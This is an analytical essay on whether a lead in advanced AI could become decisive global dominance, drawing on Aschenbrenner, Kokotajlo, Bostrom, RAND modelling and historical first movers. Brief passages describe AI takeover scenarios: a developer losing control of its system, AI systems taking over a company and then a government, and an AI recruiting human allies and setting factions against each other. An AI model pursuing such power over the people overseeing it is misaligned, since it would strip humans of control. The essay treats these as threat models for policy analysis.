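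For the first winner to dominate, progress has to jump or feed on itself. If AI improved steadily for decades, a leader that stayed six months ahead would always have slightly better weapons than its rival. That would not be enough to rule the world, even if its army adopted every improvement at once and nobody interfered. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good gave a reason to expect progress to feed on itself. A machine cleverer than any person could design a still better machine, which could do the same again, and people would soon be far behind. He called this an intelligence explosion.

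Suppose an intelligence explosion begins, but competitors work out the method from published research and reach the same level three weeks later. The leader was briefly far ahead of everyone but had no time to build anything with its new abilities.

A leader could also stay years ahead in AI and gain little power from it. Its system might prove theorems and design a perfect missile shield, but building the shield could take decades of testing and factory work. Until it was finished, rivals' missiles would still deter an attack. A small company would also have to turn its lead into an enormous gain in power. In *Superintelligence 7*, a discussion of Bostrom's book led by Grace (2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano considered a project with a billion-dollar budget. If it became 1,000 times more productive, it would still be smaller than the world's armed forces.

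If the leader could finish the shield in a year, a rival who found out might bomb the factories or threaten to launch its missiles before the shield made them useless. Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* describes the same choice for Russia if it hears that America will have nuclear weapons next year: surrender, or try something desperate to destroy the programme. The leader dominates only if such attempts fail and it isn't frightened into stopping.

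Even a developer that nobody can stop may lose control of its own AI system, in which case the system would dominate instead of the developer. Amadori and colleagues add that a state that won the race might not remain stable internally, so control of the AI could pass to a faction within the state.

The leader may instead hold back. The United States didn't use its early nuclear monopoly to attack the Soviet Union, although the mathematician John von Neumann wanted it to. Bostrom argues that many of the reasons for human restraint wouldn't apply to an artificial system, according to Dialogue Review's *Superintelligent takeover*. People are wary of staking everything they own on an even chance of doubling it, but an AI might accept the bet. If he is right, someone is more likely to use the advantage, though that user is less likely to be a government.

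The argument depends on all five premises being true, so a person who gives each one an 80 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give the whole argument about 33 per cent. Someone who expects very fast progress can reasonably give it a higher chance, because rivals would have less time to copy the leader or sabotage it. But the leader would also have less time to build weapons before its rivals made the same advances.

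### Aschenbrenner's argument

Aschenbrenner's version of the dominance claim has influenced American policy debates the most. He expects superintelligence to provide billions of automated scientists and engineers, each much cleverer than the best human ones. They could make a century of military progress in less than a decade. Robots would take over physical work, so the leader's economy might grow by tens of per cent a year and its factories could produce billions of drones.

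Aschenbrenner's evidence that this would be decisive comes from the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and roughly matched the American-led coalition in troops, tanks and artillery. But the coalition had better sensors, guided weapons and early stealth aircraft, which he considers a lead of 20 to 30 years. The coalition won the ground war in 100 hours. He puts its losses at 292 dead and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 dead and more than 3,000 tanks.

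The Gulf War stopped well short of domination, since the coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power for another twelve years. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons, so the war can't show that better technology defeats a nuclear power. Aschenbrenner argues separately that it would. He suggests that better sensors might find even the quietest submarines, swarms of mouse-sized drones might sabotage missiles before launch, and robot factories might make thousands of interceptors for each missile that remained. He admits that unknown obstacles could slow this down.

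Aschenbrenner doesn't assume that the United States will keep its lead. He wrote in 2024 that security at American AI companies was so poor that China could easily steal their methods, and that someone could explain the essentials in an hour-long phone call. He also expected strong incentives to attack a leader's data centres before its lead became permanent. So he is partly arguing that the United States should make the second and fourth premises true, by tightening security at the companies and building a lead of perhaps two years.

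He considers a safety treaty between rivals in a close race fanciful. In his plan, the United States would instead offer China a deal once it was clear that the United States would win. China would accept limits on superintelligence in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise that the United States would not interfere in its affairs. The timing is a weakness, because China would have the most reason to attack before its defeat was certain, and afterwards it would have to trust a promise that nobody could force the United States to keep.

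Some AI executives have made milder versions of the claim. Amadori and colleagues quote Amodei as writing that a temporary lead "could be parlayed into a durable advantage". They also quote Anthropic's pitch to investors that companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up in later cycles. Those cycles have barely begun, but open-weight developers were still only months behind in 2026.

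### Rivals without AGI and rivals a few months behind

Aschenbrenner claims that a state with superintelligence would dominate states that had nothing like it, and that it might also dominate a rival only months behind. The Gulf War supports the first claim to some extent, because Iraq's equipment was decades out of date, but for the same reason it doesn't support the second.

The two claims can both be true only if progress becomes fast enough to fit decades of ordinary progress into a few months. The table shows how many years of ordinary progress the leader would be ahead, calculated by multiplying the length of the lead by the speed of progress.

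| Length of lead | Ordinary pace | 10 times faster | 100 times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | 2 months | 1.7 years | 17 years |
| 6 months | 6 months | 5 years | 50 years |
| 2 years | 2 years | 20 years | 200 years |

A century of progress in a decade is ten times the ordinary pace. At that speed, a two-year lead would be worth 20 years of ordinary progress, which matches the low end of Aschenbrenner's estimate for the Gulf War, but a two-month lead would be worth only 20 months. A lead of months would be decisive only at closer to a hundred times the ordinary pace.

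Aschenbrenner also argues that a lead of months might matter because, in a rapid intelligence explosion, it could be the difference between AI at about human level and AI far above it. He thinks the stronger system might shut down a military with older technology by hacking alone. There is no precedent against which to check this claim. A rival a few months behind would also have capable AI, which could repair its networks and improve its defences.

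The claim about close rivals matters more for policy because today's rivals are that close. A government that rejects safety testing because it would delay AI development by a few months has to believe that those months could be decisive. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, think an all-out race based on this belief would itself seriously endanger American security. They want the United States to make its AI industry harder to disrupt and to prepare to counter rivals' military AI, whoever gets AGI first.

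### Kokotajlo's case for dominance without a sudden leap

Many people who doubt that the first winner would dominate expect AI to advance gradually, with many companies and countries learning from one another. Christiano agreed with Bostrom that very fast change could give one project a decisive advantage, but otherwise saw little reason to think AI was exceptional. In 2019 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later worked at OpenAI, argued that one project might dominate even without a sudden leap. The gradual change he had in mind was like the Industrial Revolution but 10 to 100 times faster.

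He restated the argument in *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*. For much of history, a country with technology 30 years ahead of everyone else's couldn't have conquered the rest of the world, but since the Industrial Revolution it probably could have. He imagined the Germany of 1939 fighting the whole world of 1910. This example overstates Germany's advantage, because it would have found few suppliers in 1910 for its tanks and aircraft. If technology advances 10 times faster, a 3-year lead should give the same advantage that a 30-year lead used to, and if it advances 100 times faster, a lead of about four months should be enough.

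Leads of that length are fairly common today, and Kokotajlo thought a company might keep one for several years. Being ahead would attract talented staff and investors, more users would bring more data, and the company could lobby for rules that hindered its competitors. Leaks and spies would shorten the lead, and so would the income the company lost by keeping inventions off the market. But an AI company would have to guard its secrets for only a few years, whereas spies during the Industrial Revolution had decades to steal secrets from a whole economy.

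Kokotajlo later found what he called a "big mistake" in this reasoning. He had confused a lead measured in ideas with one measured in time. Suppose the leader has 30 secret ideas and its rival discovers 10 a year, which puts the leader three years ahead. If research everywhere becomes ten times faster, the rival needs less than four months to find the same 30 ideas. To stay three years ahead, the leader would need 300 secret ideas.

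How far the leader can pull ahead depends on how much of its progress is private. If each project uses only its own discoveries, and makes discoveries faster the more it knows, the leader's stock of secrets can grow as fast as research speeds up. Kokotajlo compares this to two identical cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays the same. If 90 per cent of the leader's new ideas come from public research, however, most of the acceleration helps its rivals too, and the lead in time shrinks dramatically. Keeping a 3-year lead would then be almost as hard as extending a 3-year lead to 30 years would have been in the twentieth century.

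He concluded that his original argument was wrong, but he still thought a decisive advantage was possible. He guessed that one company would probably gain it if it was doing 30 per cent of the strategically relevant research when a speed-up of several years began. On this view, an official judging whether a lead will last should ask how much of the leader's progress its rivals can also use, as well as how many months ahead it is.

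Christiano accepted that a major country might pull far enough ahead to win a war easily, but he doubted that a company could. Kokotajlo replied that a company wouldn't have to fight its government if it could take over the government from within, using AI to make its lobbying and activism more effective. He usually imagined this happening after AI systems had taken over the company.

That expectation helps explain why his advice differs so much from Aschenbrenner's. Kokotajlo now directs the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that wants to delay superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Under its plan, which he discussed with Lawfare, the United States and China would be very open about their AI research so that neither felt it had to race.

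## Whether a small lead can grow into a large one

The leading AI developers are just months apart, so the first to a breakthrough could dominate only if something widened that gap faster than rivals could close it. The most discussed possibility is AI that speeds up AI research. Economic feedback could also widen the gap into a decisive economic advantage, though more slowly.

### The feedback loop in AI research

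Many technologies help to improve themselves, as when engineers use existing computers to design new ones. This doesn't necessarily accelerate progress, because research gets harder as people use up the easy ideas. Progress accelerates only if each improvement speeds up research more than the increasing difficulty slows it down.

Suppose a company takes 12 months to double the efficiency of its AI, and each doubling makes its research 50 per cent faster. If each new doubling needs 30 per cent more work than the last, the second takes 10.4 months (12 × 1.3 ÷ 1.5) and the third takes 9. If each needs 80 per cent more work instead, the second takes 14.4 months and the third 17.3. AI helps to improve AI in both cases, but progress speeds up only in the first.

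In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) call the first case self-sustaining acceleration, meaning that progress would speed up even if the company added no people or chips. They reject I. J. Good's view that an intelligence explosion would be certain, because even fully automated research could slow down if ideas became hard enough to find. In industries from farming to semiconductors, steady progress has required ever more research effort.

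They estimate how strong the feedback has to be. A simplified version of their condition is

r × p × c > 1.

Here r is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. Efficiency and effort both roughly tripled each year in the data they use, so r is about 1. The number of points a model gains on Epoch AI's capability index when efficiency rises by a given proportion is c. They put c at about 6.5. Finally, p is the proportion by which one more index point raises research effort. It has to exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15 per cent.

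### Is the feedback strong enough yet?

Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly shown that AI made software engineers faster, and one influential study found that it slowed them down. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which is below the threshold of 15 per cent. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly ninefold gain.

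Cunningham and colleagues think even the fourfold figure is very likely too high. It comes from Anthropic and relies on employees judging their own productivity. A survey of technical workers by METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times. A doubling would mean only about 4 per cent per point.

The 15 per cent threshold is also uncertain. It is based on the assumption that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If they become six times as efficient, as Ho and colleagues estimated, and research effort still only triples, the threshold falls to about 9 per cent, roughly what Anthropic's engineers reported. If they become ten times as efficient, as Epoch AI estimated, it falls to about 7 per cent. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again, and effort may well have grown faster recently. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share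 of its research compute used to run coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months.

The gain per point may also have changed recently, which the average since early 2025 would not show. If the first eight points had added nothing to productivity and the last eight had quadrupled it, the recent gain would be 19 per cent per point. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is probably too weak to sustain an acceleration now, but that it is getting stronger and could soon be strong enough.

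### Anthropic's measurements

In September 2026 Anthropic published an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude does. It rates work on a scale from 0, where AI plays no part, to 5, where AI works without human involvement. At level 4, AI "leads", meaning it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the share of work at this level rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August. Claude led or did large parts of the task in more than 90 per cent of the work, but it did not reach level 5 in any area.

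All these figures are Anthropic's own. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that the company drew on internal records, including Slack messages. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic also acknowledged that such measurements have no standard method and that using AI to judge AI's work is risky. Even if the ratings are accurate, the index measures who does the work, not how fast research advances. Anthropic reported in the same month that it had found no sustained doubling in the pace of progress.

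Automation can increase much faster than the pace of research because some steps remain slow. Suppose AI does 80 per cent of a project ten times faster, while the remaining 20 per cent takes people as long as before. The whole project becomes only about 3.6 times faster. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would be only 5 times faster. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review became the bottleneck at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code.

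The compute needed for experiments is another constraint. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only a tenth of the compute OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs. The rest went into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. An AI researcher with a thousand ideas still needs chips to test them. This need would slow every developer down, but it would favour the one with the most chips, which may well be the leader.

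The feedback may also come in spurts. If a program uses half of what the hardware can do, AI might help double its speed, but nobody can double it again without new hardware. AI may also improve mainly at jobs that a computer can check automatically, such as writing faster code. A company could then use its AI to keep speeding up its AI research, while its lead in the abilities that matter for power, such as running a factory or planning a military campaign, might grow very little.

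The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* describes three futures that Anthropic considers. The trend could stall, people could keep directing ever more productive AI, or AI could take over its own development completely. Anthropic thinks a stall is unlikely because it has seen no sign of one, and sees itself on the second path. Forecasts for the third vary widely. In a 2025 survey, experts gave a median 20 per cent chance that the growth rate of effective compute, which combines hardware and better algorithms, would triple by 2029. Expert forecasters gave 8 per cent. In May 2026, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, gave a 60 per cent chance that an AI able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028.

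### What a few months are worth

If progress did accelerate, a lead of the same number of months would become more valuable. Suppose the length of task that AI can complete doubles every four months. A developer four months ahead can then complete tasks twice as long as its rival can. If the length instead doubles every month, a four-month lead amounts to four doublings, so the leader can complete tasks 16 times as long.

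| Time to double | Advantage from a four-month lead | Advantage lost in a one-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 1.3 times | 1.06 times |
| 4 months | 2 times | 1.2 times |
| 2 months | 4 times | 1.4 times |
| 1 month | 16 times | 2 times |

The last column shows why a government might object more strongly to safety tests during an acceleration. If AI's ability doubles once a year, a month of testing leaves the leader's AI about 6 per cent less capable than it would otherwise be. If it doubles every month, the same test leaves the leader's AI half as capable.

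Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could lead to large gaps in power in this way, though they don't model a contest between developers. The table assumes that the rival stays four months behind, but Kokotajlo found that that lead shrinks if the rival can use most of the leader's discoveries. An AI that handles tasks 16 times as long isn't 16 times as powerful, and the leader has only four months before its rival can handle them too.

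### RAND's model of a growing lead

Sytsma asks whether economic feedback could widen a lead even if AI never speeds up its own development. Sytsma's RAND model has two economies, a leader and a follower, and tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their AI, how widely they use it, and how much hardware they have to run it. These gaps, together with ordinary capital such as factories, determine the gap in income. The leader starts with an advantage that lasts 3 to 24 months and then fades.

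When hardware is plentiful, two equations govern what happens next:

yearly change in x = βz − ax

yearly change in z = ρx − bz.

The gap in AI quality is x, and the gap in use is z. Both are logarithms, so equal steps represent equal ratios between the two economies. Copying and catching up close the gaps at rates a and b. The leader learns from using AI widely, which improves its quality at rate β, and better AI encourages wider use at rate ρ. As long as a and b are positive, the lead grows if

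βρ > ab.

Suppose a and b are both 0.2, so either gap would halve in about three and a half years if nothing else affected it. If β and ρ are both 0.1, the lead shrinks, eventually by about 10 per cent a year. If both are 0.3, it grows by about 10 per cent a year. Whether the lead grows doesn't depend on its initial size, so even a small lead can become enormous if the threshold is passed, and even a large one fades if it isn't.

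Sytsma calls this loop between use and quality the development flywheel. Economies can also diverge because AI improves itself. In the model, self-improvement makes the parameter *a* negative, so a gap in quality widens by itself and the two economies always diverge.

The third route depends on scarce hardware. A shortage of chips might seem to protect the follower, since the leader can't use its AI more widely without them. But a richer leader can buy more chips, learn from using them, and grow richer still. If investment responds quickly, and copying and catching up close the hardware gap at rate h, the lead grows when

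βμ > a(h − μ),

where μ is how strongly extra income feeds into hardware. Its values correspond roughly to the share of a country's output that it spends on AI infrastructure. If a and h are both 0.2 and the country spends 5 per cent, β has to exceed 0.6. If it spends 10 per cent, a β above 0.2 is enough. But 10 per cent is a wartime level of effort. In late 2025 the world was spending about 0.4 per cent of its output on cloud infrastructure. At that share β would have to be nearly 10, and the highest value that Sytsma considers is 1. With these rates of catching up, the hardware route therefore needs far more investment than the world was making in 2025.

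Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The table shows the results after 20 years for the case where investment responds quickly.

| Length of head start | Lead fades | Lead grows but stays below 100-fold | Leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20% | 34% | 46% |
| 6 months | 20% | 27% | 53% |
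| 12 months | 21% | 23% | 57% |
| 24 months | 22% | 16% | 62% |

A longer head start made extreme dominance more common but hardly changed how often the lead faded. In the middle group of runs, the leader was on average only about 30 per cent richer after 20 years.

The percentages depend on the range of values Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. Each run used a number drawn from between −0.3 and 0.5, with all values equally likely, and any number above zero meant that AI improves itself. About five-eighths of the runs therefore assumed self-improving AI. Nearly 80 per cent of those ended in a hundredfold gap, compared with about 5 per cent of the others. The upper limit of 0.5 is largely a guess, based on the assumptions that half of software progress matters for the quality gap and that rivals fail to copy a quarter of the leader's speed-up.

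Still, 82 runs of the model reached a hundredfold gap without self-improving AI, 80 of them through the hardware route, but they covered only a small part of the range Sytsma explored. The median time to reach that gap was about 14.5 years without self-improvement and 10 years with it, though the fastest self-improving cases took three.

Sytsma also tested what would happen if the follower reacted once the leader was five times richer. One policy slowed the leader's research and restricted its hardware. Its strongest version prevented a hundredfold gap in 93 per cent of the cases without self-improving AI, but in only 12 per cent of those with it. Weaker action earlier often worked better than stronger action later. But a follower might not be able to take such action. The policy resembles American chip controls, which the United States could impose partly because it was ahead.

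The model leaves out several forces that might close the gap. It has only two economies, so the follower can't find allies or buy AI from a third country. It also assumes that the rates of catching up stay the same however wide the gap becomes, though a follower may advance faster when there is more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges that allowing for this would make divergence less common and turn an endlessly growing gap into a large but limited one. The model also assumes that AI can replace human labour completely and that people never lose control of it.

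Even so, it weakens one common argument that leads can't last. When DeepSeek's R1 appeared to match leading American models in January 2025, many people concluded that China was catching up in general. Sytsma points out that a country can copy a model without matching the leader's data centres or the number of businesses that use AI. The same point also weakens the claim that the first to a breakthrough wins, because the country that gains most may be the one that uses AI most widely. China is good at building infrastructure and deploying technology on a large scale, so it could gain an advantage without the best models.

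### How long leads have lasted

Leads in model quality have been short so far. Epoch AI counted 17 changes of leader between February 2024 and June 2026, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. A company that skipped safety testing to reach first place would typically have lost it before the end of the next quarter.

The gaps between the top models are also small when ordinary users judge them. On the Arena leaderboard, people compare answers from two models and vote for the better one. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the scores for March 2026:

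| Company | Country | Arena score |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | United States | 1,503 |
| xAI | United States | 1,495 |
| Google | United States | 1,494 |
| OpenAI | United States | 1,481 |
| Alibaba | China | 1,449 |
| DeepSeek | China | 1,424 |

The scores work like chess ratings, so the difference between two models' scores predicts how often people will prefer one to the other. People would choose Anthropic's model over Alibaba's about 58 per cent of the time, and over DeepSeek's about 61 per cent.

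But these votes measure which answers people like, and ordinary questions may not reveal differences on harder tasks. American models had a clearer advantage on hacking tests, where the best Chinese open-weight models trailed by months. Gaps can also widen again. Stanford HAI found that the best closed model's lead over the best open-weight one on the Arena grew from 0.5 per cent in August 2024 to 3.3 per cent in March 2026.

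### The attack on the durable lead

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Abiri cites how quickly rivals catch up as a reason not to scrap safety rules to win the AI race. Abiri accepts for the sake of argument that AI matters greatly to national security, but thinks deregulation would help a country win only if three assumptions were true: that a lead gained through speed lasts, that regulation slows developers substantially, and that racing without safeguards makes a country safer.

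Abiri disputes the first assumption by noting that the performance gap between American and Chinese systems fell from nine per cent to two per cent in thirteen months. If leads vanish that quickly, a country that scraps safety rules gives up lasting protection for a brief advantage. The exact percentages are hard to interpret because they depend on the scoring scale. Adding 1,000 points to every Arena score, for example, would shrink the percentage gaps without changing how often people preferred one model to another. But Epoch AI's count of changes at the top also suggests that leads are short.

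Abiri's case against the second assumption is weaker. Abiri argues that clear rules can reduce uncertainty and encourage investment, and credits environmental standards for cars, for example, with the rise of the electric carmakers Tesla and BYD. But much of the research on regulation and innovation concerns environmental rules, and a rule that made a developer wait for a safety test could still delay its work. On the third assumption, Abiri argues that weaker oversight would make it easier for a country's enemies to use cyberattacks and biological weapons, and would eventually encourage the country to deploy AI that nobody could control. If every country deregulated to get ahead, all of them would face these dangers and none would keep the lead.

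A supporter of racing can reply that past turnover is weak evidence about a period when AI speeds up its own development. People did most of the research behind the leads that Epoch AI counted. By Anthropic's measure, Claude led less than 1 per cent of the company's research as late as February 2026, four months before the count ended. If AI sped up progress from doubling every four months to doubling every month, rivals could still reach the leader's current level in four months, but by then the leader would be 16 times ahead of them rather than twice.

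This reply is reasonable, but if the past is a poor guide to an accelerating future, the supporter also can't use past cases to show that the leader would keep its discoveries secret. The rival would have its own AI researchers, and could also copy or steal the leader's work. The supporter has to show that acceleration is likely soon and that most of its benefits would stay with the leader. Cunningham and colleagues find the feedback getting stronger, which gives some support to the first point, but their model doesn't cover the second.

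The uncertainty also weakens the case for dropping safety rules now. A government could keep mandatory tests while leads remain short and review them if progress began to speed up. If feedback were starting to favour the leader, one developer would probably stay at the top for much longer than seven weeks. But public rankings might not show the change, because a company could use its best model for research without releasing it. Governments would need access to developers' internal measurements to notice in time.

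## What became of earlier first movers

Nobody has yet built AI that can take over its own development, so most of the evidence about first movers comes from older technologies. People most often cite the atomic bomb, because the United States had it four years before its main rival.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The United States tested its first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its own on 29 August 1949, just over 49 months later. In principle, the Americans could have kept the weapon for themselves by using that time to destroy the Soviet bomb programme, or by threatening to.

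They had few bombs to do it with. The Department of Energy's *Declassification of Certain Characteristics of the United States Nuclear Weapon Stockpile* gives the official totals:

| Year | Bombs built that year | Total stockpile |
|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 2 |
| 1946 | 7 | 9 |
| 1947 | 4 | 13 |
| 1948 | 43 | 50 |
| 1949 | 123 | 170 |
| 1950 | 264 | 299 |

(Gartner, in *U.S. strategic nuclear weapons*, has higher totals, including 110 for 1948, but the same steep rise.)

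Delivering the bombs was also difficult, as Avey describes in *The Soviet Union versus the United States*. Until mid-1948 only about 30 to 35 bombers could carry them, and those bombers needed foreign bases to reach Soviet targets. A crew of 39 took nearly two days to assemble one bomb, and all the crews together could prepare only two a day. Preparing the 50 bombs of 1948 would therefore have taken 25 days. Late that year General Curtis LeMay, the new head of Strategic Air Command, ordered a practice attack. Half the simulated bombs missed by more than 10,100 feet (about three kilometres), too far for a Hiroshima-sized bomb to destroy its target.

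The Soviet Union had about 175 divisions, while the Western allies could muster about ten in Europe. American officials estimated in November 1948 that the Soviet army could overrun the continent in about six months. If the United States had attacked, it might therefore have lost the allies it wanted to protect.

In October 1947 the Joint Chiefs of Staff thought that 150 atomic bombs would be enough to defeat the Soviet Union, according to a PBS timeline. The stockpile did not reach 150 until 1949, the year the American monopoly ended, and by then military planners were less confident. The Harmon Report of May 1949 concluded that an atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but might unite the population against the United States (Gentile, 2000, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*). In the war plan they approved that December, the Joint Chiefs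 expected the allies to lose most of Western Europe and then fight their way back, much as they had in 1944.

Some Americans wanted to attack anyway. In December 1947, a board that had studied nuclear tests at Bikini Atoll urged the government to be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage. The Joint Chiefs sent President Truman the report with the relevant passages marked. The British philosopher Bertrand Russell, a well-known pacifist, called for preventive war the same month. In 1950, after the monopoly had ended, General Orvil Anderson recommended it in an interview and lost his post as head of the Air War College. Truman later wrote, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace." Gentile thinks preventive war never became official policy partly because Americans believed their country should not strike first.

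The American nuclear monopoly had some influence on Soviet behaviour. Stalin gave up his request for an occupation zone in Japan, withdrew his troops from Iran and dropped his demands on Turkey. But in June 1948, despite the monopoly, he blockaded the western half of Berlin. Truman sent B-29 bombers to Europe as a warning, though these could not carry atomic weapons. When the allies supplied the city by air, Stalin accepted defeat rather than start a war. Avey attributes this restraint partly to the bomb, but admits there is little direct evidence of how Soviet leaders thought about it during the crisis. Holloway argues in *Nuclear Weapons and the Escalation of the Cold War, 1945-1962* that the bomb also made Stalin more stubborn in negotiations, because he feared that any compromise would look weak and invite more pressure.

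Two weeks after Hiroshima, Stalin ordered a crash programme to build an atomic bomb. It succeeded several years earlier than the CIA had thought probable. American decisions about diplomacy and troop numbers depended on how long the country's nuclear monopoly would last, as Asterisk's *How Long Until Armageddon?* points out, and officials badly misjudged this.

The United States stayed far ahead in numbers after 1949, with 1,169 bombs by 1953 and more than 18,000 by 1960. Even so, the Stimson Center's *Why Strategic Superiority Still Doesn't Matter* (2026) concludes that no American president who faced a real prospect of nuclear war believed dominance was achievable or safe.

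The American nuclear monopoly is good evidence that a decisive invention need not give its owner control over a large rival. But the United States did not try very hard to gain that control. It built only four bombs in 1947 but 123 in 1949, so a government set on domination might have built a larger arsenal sooner. We can't tell from this case how such a government would have fared.

### HMS Dreadnought

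Britain completed the battleship HMS *Dreadnought* in December 1906. Older battleships carried both large and medium guns, while *Dreadnought* had ten 12-inch guns and steam turbines that made it faster than any other battleship. Germany's first comparable ship, the *Nassau*, entered service in October 1909, nearly three years later.

Here too, someone suggested using force before the rival caught up. Admiral John Fisher, who had pushed for the new ship, proposed to King Edward VII that the navy destroy the German fleet in harbour without warning. The king reportedly told him he must be mad. In any case, *Dreadnought* was a single ship, and Britain needed years to build enough like it to replace its battle fleet.

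Building *Dreadnought* also hurt Britain, because it made older battleships much less valuable and Britain had more of them than anyone else. Germany could now compete by building new ships, without first matching the whole British fleet. But Britain could not have avoided this by waiting, because the United States and Japan were already planning similar ships.

Britain kept its naval superiority by outbuilding Germany. After a public panic over German shipbuilding, the government agreed to pay for eight more large warships under its 1909 programme. When war began in 1914, Britain had roughly three dreadnoughts for every two German ones. Its shipyards and tax revenue sustained the advantage long after the original invention stopped being a secret.

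### British industrialisation

Britain's industrial lead lasted much longer. Its factories were spinning cotton by machine in the 1770s, decades before most of continental Europe did so on a large scale. To stop the knowledge from spreading, the government banned skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricted machinery exports until 1843. Samuel Slater, a young mill manager, left for America in 1789 anyway. He had memorised how the machines worked, and he soon helped build a successful cotton mill in Rhode Island.

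Industry gave Britain great power over countries that had little industry. In the First Opium War (1839–1842), a small British force with steamships defeated China, which had a far larger population. Britain never gained similar power over its European neighbours, which bought or copied its machines. It continued to rely on alliances against them, as in the Crimean War of the 1850s, when it fought alongside France and the Ottoman Empire against Russia.

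The economic historian Paul Bairoch estimated that Britain's share of world manufacturing fell from 23 per cent in 1880 to 14 per cent in 1913, while the American share rose from 15 to 32 per cent. British output was still growing, but larger countries had adopted the same methods.

Britain's case is some of the best evidence that a first mover's lead affects distant and close rivals differently. A lead of several decades let Britain impose terms on China, but France was close enough behind to remain a great power.

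### The Spanish conquests

Hernán Cortés landed in Mexico in 1519 with roughly 500 soldiers, and the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, fell two years later. In 1532 Francisco Pizarro captured the Inca emperor Atahualpa with 168 men. The Spaniards had steel weapons, horses, guns and ocean-going ships, none of which their opponents had. Participants in the discussion led by Grace therefore offered the conquests as an example of a decisive strategic advantage, and one argued that it was not a fluke because it happened twice.

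Besides their technology, the Spaniards had help from local allies and disease. The Aztecs drove Cortés out of Tenochtitlan in 1520 and killed hundreds of his men. When he returned, he had Spanish reinforcements and tens of thousands of local allies, above all from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Aztecs. By then smallpox brought by the Europeans had killed much of the city's population, including its new emperor. Disease had probably also reached the Incas before Pizarro did. It may have killed the previous emperor, whose sons then fought a civil war over the succession.

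The conquest of Peru also took longer than the famous ambush suggests. In 1536 the Incas, who had begun to use captured horses and weapons, besieged the Spaniards in Cusco for months. An independent Inca state survived in the mountains until 1572.

Kokotajlo replied in the same discussion that the allies don't weaken the comparison, because an AI could also find human allies and set factions against one another. That's a fair point about how a takeover might work, but the allies make it harder to know how much the technology contributed, since nobody can rerun the siege of Tenochtitlan without them or without smallpox. The opponents also knew nothing of Spanish weapons before the Spaniards arrived, whereas the United States and China watch each other's AI closely.

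### Bostrom's table of lags

Bostrom took a more systematic approach in *Superintelligence*. He listed the years in which various states first acquired six strategic technologies of the twentieth century. The first two states were always the United States and the Soviet Union:

| Technology | First | Second | Approximate lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic (fission) bomb | United States, 1945 | Soviet Union, 1949 | 4 years |
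| Hydrogen (fusion) bomb | United States, 1952 | Soviet Union, 1953 | 9 months |
| Satellite launch | Soviet Union, 1957 | United States, 1958 | 4 months |
| Human spaceflight | Soviet Union, 1961 | United States, 1961 | 3 weeks |
| Intercontinental missile | United States, 1959 | Soviet Union, 1960 | 1 year or less |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | United States, 1970 | Soviet Union, 1975 | 5 years |

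Bostrom concluded that the typical lag was a few months to a few years. He compared this with how long AI might take to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If the change takes hours or days, the leader will very probably finish before anyone else starts. If it takes months or years, there could be one winner or several. If it takes decades, several projects will probably go through it at the same time.

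*The Kinetics of an Intelligence Explosion*, a chapter of the same book, describes one way the change could happen very fast. A single missing idea might hold AI back for years, and whoever found it might take a system from below human level to far above it in one step.

The lags depend on what counts as the same technology. The Soviet device of 1953 was an intermediate type of hydrogen bomb, according to Holloway, and the Soviet Union tested a full equivalent of the American design only in November 1955, which makes the lag three years. Similarly, the first Soviet cosmonaut orbited the Earth, while the first American in space only went up and came down again. An American reached orbit nine months later.

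Bostrom expected better surveillance and closer global ties to shorten such lags. But he thought some gap would remain, because one team may have better people or pick a better approach, and a rival would need months to switch even if it could watch everything. His inference about AI seems sound if AI's final leap is that fast. The table can't show whether it will be, because none of the six technologies made its own next version.

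### Why inventors often fail to benefit

A lag measures how long a rival takes to get a technology, but armies and economies can take much longer to use it well. Michael Horowitz, who rejected the comparison between AI and nuclear weapons, set out a theory of why in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010). He argued that adopting a military innovation takes money and organisational change. The technology costs more if there are no commercial buyers to share the expense. Organisations find change harder if they are old, have a narrow idea of their purpose, or spend little on experiments.

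Expensive innovations that fit existing habits spread to other rich states fairly quickly. Those that demand major changes in organisation spread more slowly, so the first to master them may stay ahead for a long time. Suicide bombing, for example, was cheap but organisationally difficult to adopt. Some newer militant groups took it up, while the Provisional IRA, which had its own established methods, did not.

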